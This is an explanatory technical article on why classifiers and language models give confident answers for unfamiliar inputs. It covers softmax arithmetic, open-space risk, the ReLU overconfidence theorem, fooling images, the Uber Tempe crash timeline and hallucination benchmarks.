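# Why AI systems confidently mistake the unfamiliar for the familiar, and what makes them say "I don't know"

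## What the failure is and how it differs from an ordinary mistake

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories. If engineers train one only on photographs of cats and dogs, and a user then gives it a photograph of an airplane, it can only answer "cat" or "dog". It returns one of them, and may attach a confidence of 98 percent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain how this can happen in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training taught the program features that separate cats from dogs, but gave it no reason to learn what separates both from everything else. If the airplane has some of the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the program can confidently answer "dog", even though the airplane looks nothing like one.

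Many machine-learning systems return a familiar label or a plausible answer, often with high confidence, for an input they have no basis to judge. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that labels selfies as dishes. A chatbot that invents a date of birth does something similar, at least on the surface. For language models, the usual term is hallucination, a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. The desired behavior in all these cases is abstention, which means that the system declines to give a label or an answer.

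A classifier's confidence is easy to misread because it only compares the classes the classifier was trained on. Engineers train an image classifier on a large set of labeled photographs, and each distinct label is a class. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. For a new picture, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and scales them to sum to one, and the largest result is the softmax confidence. If the only classes are "dog" and "cat", logits of 5 and 1 give about 98 percent for "dog" and 2 percent for "cat". Because the two probabilities must sum to one, none is left for "neither". A confidence of 98 percent therefore means that "dog" scored far above "cat", which can happen even when the picture shows an airplane.

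A cat-and-dog classifier's confidence may still be reliable on actual cats and dogs. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the pictures it labels with 80 percent confidence are labeled correctly. But calibration is measured over a whole collection of inputs, and a classifier can be well calibrated on one collection and not on another. If it labeled a thousand airplanes "dog" with 98 percent confidence, every label would be wrong.

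Most systems rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a system receives in use come from the same source as its training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A change of source is called a distribution shift, and it can be covariate or semantic. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in *P(X)*, the distribution of inputs *X*, that leaves the relation between inputs and their labels *Y* unchanged. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data, which changes *P(Y)* and therefore *P(X)*. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes because an input can shift along either or both. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a cartoon of an airplane shifts along both.

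### Four kinds of difficult input

Classifiers make mistakes for several reasons, and only one of them explains the airplane error. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lectures by Dietterich (2021), lists four threats: ambiguous features, unreliable labels in the training data, too little relevant training data, and a class that was never in the training data. If we set aside unreliable labels and add covariate shift, we have four kinds of input to distinguish.

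A photograph of a cat and a dog on the same sofa is an example of an ambiguous known input. Both "cat" and "dog" are correct, so the classifier should divide its confidence between them. Li and colleagues point out that many images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, show objects from more than one class. The uncertainty in such cases is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data itself, and more training photographs would not remove it.

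A hairless cat is a rare known input if the training data held only three photographs of hairless cats. "Cat" is the right label, and if the classifier misses it, that is because it had few examples to learn from. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a few hundred more photographs might remove it.

An ink drawing of a cat shows a known class in an unfamiliar form, so the label still applies. This is called covariate shift. Li and colleagues argue that raising an alarm is the wrong response in many such cases. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants a diagnostic system that keeps working, and one that flags every image as unusual is of little use.

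The airplane is a truly novel input because its correct label is not among those the system learned. In the other three cases, a better classifier with the same two labels could have answered correctly, so those errors are ordinary mistakes. For the airplane, both labels are wrong, so further practice at telling cats from dogs would not help and abstention is the only acceptable result.

Having a system abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, say 70 percent, may not stop it from misclassifying unfamiliar inputs, because an airplane classified with 98 percent confidence would still pass. Statisticians call this approach classification with a reject option. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) explains that it still assumes every input belongs to a known class, and that it rejects inputs the system might confuse with one another, such as the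 picture of the two animals on the sofa. In open-set recognition, the system must classify inputs from known classes and also reject inputs from unknown ones.

Geng and colleagues also sort classes by how much information a system's builders can give it about them. "Known known" classes have labeled examples. "Known unknown" classes have examples only of what to reject, such as pictures of background scenery, which the builders can use to train an explicit "other" class. "Unknown known" classes have no examples, but the builders have a description of their attributes. "Unknown unknown" classes have neither examples nor a description, and open-set recognition has to deal with these. If airplanes are such a class, a system whose "other" class was trained on scenery may still fail to reject them.

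Many of the inputs a system receives can be novel. Dietterich describes BugID, a project to assess the health of freshwater streams by counting their insects. Its classifier covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency with about 90 percent accuracy, but that figure applies only to specimens from those classes. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up small rocks, leaves and trash. In 2011 the team estimated an equal error rate of 20 percent for separating the 54 classes from novel ones. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system would accept one in five novel specimens as known and reject one in five known specimens as novel. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until someone dealt with the novel classes.

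Researchers summarize this trade-off between the two errors with a few standard measures. A novelty detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs based on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random known one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of known inputs. For systems that may abstain for any reason, coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those answers. A system can achieve a low selective risk by answering very few inputs, so the two measures need to be read together.

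### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the vehicle's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her from moment to moment.

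| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
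| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It gave each object a goal typical of its class (a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane) and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions. When the label changed, the software discarded those positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or traveling along the next lane. The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard for a collision it could no longer prevent. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

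The classification failure was one of several things that led to the crash. The NTSB named the human operator as the probable cause because she was looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The case is an imperfect example of confident error. The system had to choose among categories, each of which affected what the car did next, but the case does not show steady high confidence. The labels kept changing, and the NTSB's timeline gives labels and paths but no confidence scores. The woman was also not a truly novel input, since "pedestrian" was one of the available labels and the right one. The case is therefore closer to the hairless cat, a known class in an unusual configuration, than to the airplane.

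The software also had a label for unknown objects, "other", which it applied to her repeatedly. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main document, the software assigned no goal to objects with this label and treated their current position as fixed. It therefore predicted that an object it could not identify would stay still, and it did not count the object as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. The company replayed the sensor data through a later version and reported that the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes too, so the replay cannot show how much keeping the history helped.

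### Systems that can write "I don't know"

A standard classifier has no output for ignorance unless its builders add one. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can produce the sentence "I don't know" because its output can be almost any text. It generates that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities, selects a token and appends it. Each step resembles classification with a very large number of classes.

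A language model often gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the way models are fitted to the patterns of language. They think producing text one token at a time explains little, though it might seem to force a model that has begun "was born on" to finish with some date. Their reason is that any way of producing text, including human speech, can be described as a series of next-word choices.

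How often models guess like this varies widely and has changed fast. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 difficult factual questions to a range of models and told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Of the questions each model failed to get right, it measured the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than answering partially or abstaining. In November 2025 that share was 81 percent for GPT-5, 64 percent for Grok 4 and 26 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised question set from October 2026, lists a low of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for the next best model. The two question sets differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a language model can clearly abstain most of the time when it lacks an answer. The instruction in these tests did not specify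 how sure a model should be before answering. A confidence target sets a probability of being right below which the system should abstain.

"Confidence" is less definite for a language model than for a classifier, which attaches a number to its label. A language model's answer sounds confident because it is stated without a hedge, even though the underlying probabilities may be spread across many possible answers. Three different birthdays in three attempts suggest that no single date was much more likely than the others, yet each reply stated one as fact.

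Nothing about the birthday question looked strange. A suitable detector could in principle tell from the picture alone that the airplane differs from every cat and dog, but birthday questions and names are both ordinary, and the system lacked only the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labeling photographs of pets with each animal's birthday instead of "cat" or "dog". No algorithm, however advanced, can learn to predict those labels, even though the photographs are all familiar. An input can therefore be novel, in the sense that the system never learned its answer, without being out-of-distribution in any visible way, just as the ink drawing of a cat is out-of-distribution without being novel.

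The airplane labeled "dog" and the invented birthday may therefore not be the same failure. Both systems fitted patterns in their training data and returned something familiar when those patterns didn't apply. But only the language model was able to abstain, and the airplane was foreign to the classifier, while a question about a birthday is commonplace. The Tempe software had a label for the unknown and used it, but went wrong in what it did next. If these failures share a single cause, a remedy for one should work for the others, at least in outline. Otherwise, a good novelty detector for images may not help a chatbot asked about a birthday.

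## Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Most of an image classifier's layers convert the pixels of a picture into features, a list of numbers that measure patterns useful for telling the classes apart. The final layer turns these features into the logits that softmax works on. Softmax is the easiest place to start looking for the source of the airplane's 98 percent, because it is a single formula. For three classes with logits *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the probability of the first class is:

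*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)]

Suppose the logits are 3, 0 and 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the first class gets 20.1 out of 22.1, or 91 percent. If the logits are 13, 10 and 10, every exponential is exp(10) times larger. That factor cancels, so the first class gets 91 percent again. Logits of −7, −10 and −10 also give 91 percent.

Softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level. If we read a logit as the evidence for a class, strong evidence for every class can produce the same confidence as weak evidence for every class. Training does not correct this, because the usual objective depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label, and therefore only on the differences between logits. It does not push the network to lower all its logits when a picture looks strange. Multiplying all the logits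 by a number greater than 1, however, widens the gaps between them and raises the confidence. Doubling 3, 0 and 0 to 6, 0 and 0 raises it from 91 to 99.5 percent.

### Unlimited territory

A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including those that resemble nothing in its training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. The boundary divides the space of inputs into two halves that each go on forever. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds, and the dog photographs occupy a small part of the "dog" half. The classifier also labels a raccoon a dog if it falls elsewhere in that half, because there is no boundary on the far side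 of the dogs.

Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from any known example open space. The open space risk of a classifier is the fraction of the territory it assigns to a class that lies in open space:

*R*(*f*) = (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* over *O*) / (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* over *S*)

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space, and *S* is a large ball that contains both *O* and the training examples of the class. If 99 percent of the region labeled "dog" inside the ball is far from any known dog, the open space risk is 0.99. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimizing the sum of this risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. Without the error term, a system could reach a very low open space risk by rejecting almost everything, including most dogs.

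The definition is more useful as a way of thinking than as a measurement. Geng and colleagues call it qualitative, since the unknown classes are assumed to be unavailable during training. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, note that it does not specify how to measure distance, or in what space. They argue for measuring distance between a network's features instead of between image pixels.

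In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult show how to limit the region where a classifier applies a label. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each training example and count everything outside the balls as open space. Each class has a score that falls as an input moves away from the known examples, and the classifier accepts a label only if its score reaches a minimum. A strict enough minimum brings the open space risk to zero, but the classifier may then recognize little beyond its training examples. Scheirer and colleagues' remedy was to add a second flat boundary parallel to the first. This limits the "dog" region to a slab, but in two or more dimensions the slab still extends forever between its two faces.

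Requiring a minimum softmax confidence does not reliably reject unfamiliar inputs, even if the logits fall with distance. Consider a classifier whose input is a single number, *x*, and whose two classes are centered on −1 and +1. Let each logit be minus half the squared distance from *x* to the center of the class. The difference between the logits is then 2*x*, and the confidence in the right-hand class is 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*)). At *x* = 1, the exact center of that class, the confidence is 88 percent. At *x* = 10, nine units from the nearest center, it is almost 100 percent. The logits there are only −40.5 and −60.5, so the input fits neither class, but the confidence is high because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 20.

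### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves like this example in almost every direction. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The rest of a ReLU network mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The switching divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region the logits follow one formula, *Vx* + *a*, where *x* is the input, *V* is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and *a* is a list of constants.

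According to the theorem, if we multiply almost any input *x* by a growing number *α*, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line, the softmax confidence in one of the classes approaches 100 percent.

The proof relies on the regions being convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the moving input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class *k* is *α*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the row of *V* for that class. As *α* grows, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* and every other logit grows at a constant rate. The constants *a*ₖ become negligible, and the softmax confidence in that class approaches 100 percent.

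The result depends on three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, as described above. This covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the common kinds of pooling, provided that their only other components are ReLUs or close variants.
- No region may have two identical rows in its matrix *V*, because two classes with identical rows would never separate. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition everywhere. "Almost any" input excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the lead.
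- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Some obvious remedies fail for networks that meet these conditions. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to soften overconfident predictions, but the network still reaches the same confidence, only farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network assigns these distant inputs high confidence. Replacing the softmax confidence with a more elaborate measure is also not enough. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the analysis to several other measures of uncertainty, some of which combine the outputs of multiple ReLU networks, and proves that they also settle at fixed values far from the data.

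The third condition is false for images, since the brightness of a pixel has a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers moved those values back into it. The networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence to at least 98.7 percent of the images. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, but its construction can still produce valid images that a network labels with confidence.

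Other kinds of data have no such limits. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks whose inputs include time. It reports that the limiting behavior already appears a few years beyond the observed time points, which is a range where a doctor could easily ask for a prediction.

Many newer networks break the first condition instead, because they contain layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size for each input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied networks that predict numbers instead of labels. They proved that in an idealized, infinitely wide network, a single such layer keeps the average output within fixed limits however far away the input is. In small experiments with ordinary networks, those without the layer continued the trend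 at the edge of the training data, while those with it leveled off. For classifiers, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that layer normalization stops confidence from approaching 100 percent as inputs move farther away. Batch normalization, which takes its scale from the training data, may not. But limited logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives 99.995 percent confidence.

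### Fooling images

Before anyone proved the theorem, researchers already knew from experiments that networks could confidently classify nonsense. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to evolve images that a network would classify with high confidence. Their program kept the best image found so far for each class. At every step it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class than the one stored for that class, the program replaced the stored image with the new one.

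The researchers evolved two kinds of image. For the first, the program altered pixels independently, which produced something like television static. For the second, it altered a small pattern-generating network, which produced regular shapes with symmetry and repetition. Within 200 generations, a network trained on MNIST classified both kinds as digits with a median confidence of 99.99 percent, although the images looked nothing like digits.

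A network trained on ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the static images reached a median confidence of 21.59 percent, although those for 45 classes reached at least 99 percent. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. Even with three networks combined, the program found images for 231 classes that received an average confidence of at least 90 percent.

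Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining the networks with the images labeled as a separate class. On MNIST this made no difference, even after 15 rounds of breeding and retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly bred patterns from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. The retrained network had apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern generator. It put 45 of 70 other images made with the same kind of generator into the "fooling" class, although people could recognize the objects in them. Such training may therefore do little to lower confidence on novel inputs of a different style.

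Their leading explanation was that a network trained to separate classes may give each class far more space than its examples occupy, so an image can be deep inside the "starfish" region without being near any photograph of a starfish. The experiment shows that a search can find such images. It did not measure how often a network is confident about an unfamiliar image that nobody designed to fool it, and the networks it tested are now very old.

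### Why many unfamiliar images get lower confidence

Softmax confidence works moderately well for detecting novel inputs, which it would not do if classifiers were routinely more confident far from their training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it typically achieves an AUROC of 75 to 99 percent when the novel inputs come from an unrelated collection of images. Methods designed for the purpose usually add only 1 to 5 points.

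Pearce and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, because they and Hein and colleagues use "far" differently. Hein and colleagues move an input outward by multiplying its values. For an image, that mostly means making it brighter, and it is not obvious that a very bright 7 should count as unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues use "far" for images of unfamiliar things with ordinary pixel values. They argue that two tendencies of trained networks lower confidence on many of these images.

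The first tendency is in the final layer, where training pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster and moves the clusters apart until the class directions are evenly spread. With three classes, the directions are 120 degrees apart. This leaves large areas between the clusters where no class scores much higher than the others. To test whether the arrangement matters, the researchers trained networks on three classes of digits, with the final layer fixed in different arrangements, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Accuracy on digits was at least 99.2 percent in every case. The AUROC was 98.9 percent with the even arrangement and between 69.5 and 73.6 percent with three uneven ones.

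The second tendency is that a deep network works as a filter. Its layers respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, and a picture of something else usually contains fewer of those patterns, or contains them in odd combinations. Pearce and colleagues combine the two tendencies in a simplified formula for the confidence:

confidence = 1 / [1 + (*K* − 1) exp(−*s*(1/(*K* − 1) + *c*))]

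*K* is the number of classes, *s* is the overall strength of the features, and *c* measures how closely their combination matches that of the nearest class, with 1 for a perfect match. With ten classes, a strength of 10 and a perfect match, the confidence is 99.99 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the strength drops to 2, and to 48 percent if the strength stays at 10 but the match drops to 0.1. The formula is approximate because it assumes a perfectly even final layer.

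Some direct evidence supports the filtering idea. The researchers trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and showed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all looked like noisy digits. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, also note that researchers commonly observe stronger features for known inputs than for novel ones. However, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that tight clustering can make novel inputs harder to separate from known ones. It also describes an especially severe loss of variety in the features of networks trained on a single kind of image.

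Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much extrapolation and feature overlap contribute to the failures of softmax confidence. In extrapolation, a novel input lands beyond the known clusters, as in the theorem. In feature overlap, a novel input and a known one end up with the same features. To separate the two, they compared softmax confidence with a second score, which measures how common a set of features was in training and so can detect only novel inputs that land outside the clusters. Across five collections of images, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 88.4 percent and the second score 92.6 percent. They therefore attributed the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation, together with ambiguity among the known classes, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to overlap.

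The results behind these averages varied with the training data. For networks trained on digits or clothing, extrapolation accounted for a larger loss than overlap. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, extrapolation accounted for a loss of 2.0 points and overlap for 17.5. The split also depends on how good the second score is, since any input it misses for another reason counts as overlap. Overlap almost disappeared in networks first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a narrower task, but they were tested on telling apart such things as flowers, satellite images and pets, which makes unfamiliar inputs easy to detect.

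A classifier can also have a good AUROC and still make confident errors, because AUROC measures only whether novel inputs rank below known ones in confidence. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9 percent on its own test images and 76.4 percent on CIFAR-100 images, which show other kinds of things. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, as Pearce and colleagues would expect, but it was still far above the 10 percent that an even split among ten classes would give.

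### Repairs that work far away

A radial basis function network avoids this problem by design. Each training example adds a bump to the logits, and the bump's height shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from every example, all the logits approach zero and softmax divides the confidence evenly among the classes. In the earlier example with centers at −1 and +1, suppose each logit equals 5 exp(−*d*²) at a distance *d* from its center. The confidence is then 99 percent at *x* = 1 and 50 percent at *x* = 10. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens and calculated how far away an input has to be for the confidence to be nearly even. They called obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks an important open problem.

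For ordinary networks, they proposed a training method instead. It adds images of random noise to the training data, searches near each one for the variation that the network classifies with the highest confidence, and trains the network to divide its confidence evenly among the classes on that variation. The method had a large effect but gives no guarantee, because the trained network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. On CIFAR-10, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled up to reach 99.9 percent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

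PreLoad, a method from Rashid and colleagues, provides a guarantee without giving up ordinary networks. It adds an extra class for novel inputs and calculates its logit from the squares of the features, using only positive weights. The other logits grow in proportion to the features, so when the features become 100 times larger, those logits grow about 100-fold while the extra one grows about 10,000-fold. Far enough from the training data, the network must therefore choose the extra class. Rashid and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks under a condition like the one on identical rows. They also proved that, for any network, the confidence in a known class cannot approach 100 percent as the input moves away from the training data.

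The tests of the method used noise scaled up 10,000 times and six sets of more realistic inputs, including unfamiliar photographs and ordinary noise. The table gives the FPR@95, the share of novel inputs accepted as known, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Scaled-up noise | Realistic sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Statistical model of the features | 0% | 38.0% |
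| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Rejecting inputs far from the training data evidently does not ensure that a method will reject realistic novel ones. The statistical model rejected all the scaled-up noise but accepted 38 percent of the realistic novel inputs. The ordinary extra class was unreliable on the noise but did as well as PreLoad on the realistic sets. Both methods trained their extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images, which probably explains their good results on the realistic sets better than the squared features do. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, PreLoad still accepted 25.9 percent of the realistic novel inputs.

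Hein and colleagues' training method has the same limit. It reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 82.5 to 10 percent, and on photographs of house numbers from 80.0 to 26.3 percent. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 76.4 percent.

A guarantee about distant inputs does not cover a novel input that lies close to known ones. Open space risk, as Bendale and Boult define it, leaves out such cases because it covers only the space outside the balls around training examples. They acknowledge that their method for deep networks, which compares a picture's pattern of activations with the average for its class, may fail to reject an unknown species of shark if the network was trained on other sharks. Measuring distance between features can also miss a difference that was visible in the pixels, because no final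 layer can tell an airplane from a dog if the network gives them the same features.

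## How networks respond to familiar features instead of novelty

Each feature in an image network comes from a detector, a part of the network that responds to a particular pattern. In a cat-and-dog classifier, a detector for long snouts prevents some errors. Training doesn't favor a detector for wings, because it wouldn't prevent any. When the network processes a picture of an airplane, the wings may therefore have no effect on the features.

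*Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (Xu and Kao, 2025) describes a small experiment with two networks. One was trained to separate blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by color alone. The other had red circles as a third class, so it also had to use shape. Xu and Kao then gave both networks new combinations, such as green rectangles and pink ellipses, and measured how far their features lay from those of the nearest known class. The three-class network separated every new combination from the known classes at least as well as the two-class network did. The two-class network still kept some information about shape. When Xu and Kao froze its features and trained a new final layer to tell green circles from green rectangles, it was right 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent using the three-class network's features.

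A feature that all the training classes share is especially likely to disappear. Knowing that a picture is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved that an idealized network would discard such features completely. They assume that training minimizes:

*L* = *I*(*x*; *h*) − *β* *I*(*h*; *y*)

Here *x* is the picture, *h* its features and *y* its label. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term raises *L* as the features retain more detail from the picture, and the second lowers *L* as they reveal more about the label. A detail unrelated to the label only raises *L*, so *L* is lowest when the features leave such details out. In the researchers' example, a model classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character,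 as a dinosaur because it did not use color to recognize dinosaurs.

Real networks may not compress their inputs this thoroughly, but they can still lose a lot of information. Yang, Kar and colleagues report a false positive rate of 53 percent at a 95 percent true positive rate (FPR@95) for models trained on medical images and tested on handwritten digits.

### The Familiarity Hypothesis

A network can give novel objects lower scores without detecting anything new in them. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that this happens mainly because familiar features are missing. Pearce and colleagues' idea of the network as a filter is similar, but Dietterich and Guyer traced the effect to individual features. They used the largest logit as their score because, unlike softmax, it preserves the overall level of the logits. A lower score suggests a more novel image.

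The logit of class *k* is a weighted sum of the features, apart from a possible constant:

*z*ₖ = *w*₁ₖ*h*₁ + *w*₂ₖ*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙₖ*h*ₙ

Each *h* is the activation of one feature, or how strongly its detector responds, and each *w* is the weight of that feature for the class. Their product is the feature's contribution to the logit. Suppose "dog" depends on fur, with a weight of 1, and a snout, with a weight of 1.5. A dog that activates these features at 3 and 2 has a logit of 3 + 3 = 6. An airplane has no fur, but its faintly snout-like nose activates the snout feature at 1, so its logit is 1.5. Its wings contribute nothing. The airplane's logit is low only because it barely activates the dog features, and a dog half hidden behind a fence could have the same logit.

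Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network they had trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. Images of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, while images of novel classes had about 6.

They then examined which features lower the score. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They tested it on images from PASCAL VOC, a collection that marks the outline of each object, so they could blur the object and leave the background sharp. They call a feature a presence feature if blurring lowers its average activation on images of a class, because it responds to something in the object, and an absence feature if blurring raises that activation. Either kind can count for or against a class, which gives four types. The table illustrates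 them for the class "dog" and shows how much each contributed to the low score of the most novel-looking image, compared with average images of the class it resembled most.

| Type | Example | Effect on the logit if the object disappears | Drop explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | A snout counts for "dog" | Falls | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Missing fur counts against "dog" | Falls | 1.114 |
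| Positive absence | Missing whiskers count for "dog" | Rises | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Pointed ears count against "dog" | Rises | 0.130 |

Missing positive presence features account for 83 percent of the total and nearly all the variation in scores across the 857 novel images. However, the method may miss one way that networks respond to novelty. A wheel detector could count against "dog", but it would fit none of the four types because blurring a dog would hardly change the detector's activation.

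### Three predictions

If scores depend on familiar features, the largest logit should detect novel objects better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. A logit weights the features that matter for its class, whereas the distance treats all features as potentially relevant to every class. On CIFAR-10, the largest logit had an AUROC of 88.3 percent and the Mahalanobis distance 59.7 percent. The logit also did much better in the other four tests. In Pearce and colleagues' experiments, however, the feature-based score did better than softmax confidence, so the advantage may not be universal. Pearce and colleagues took their novel images from unrelated datasets, while Dietterich and Guyer mostly held out classes from the same dataset, which may explain the difference.

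Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that hiding a known object would make it look novel. When they blurred the known objects in the PASCAL images, the AUROC fell from 67.1 to 54.0 percent, which is close to guessing. Such a detector can therefore wrongly flag a known object as novel when it is partly out of view.

Their remaining prediction was that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. They chose 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100, then compared a network trained only on the known classes with one also trained on the other 80. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7 to 88.6 percent. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, as the hypothesis would suggest. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the improvement, that the richer features made novelty itself detectable.

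### When a new object has familiar features

The same arithmetic can lead a network to classify a novel object as a known one. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of a fox whose fur and snout activate the features at 3 and 2, as a dog's would. The "dog" logit is again 6. If the "cat" logit is 1, the softmax confidence in "dog" is 99.3 percent. The fox's other traits can change this only if the network has detectors for them and gives those detectors enough weight. Li and colleagues base their criticism of novelty detectors on this kind of overlap between known and novel features.

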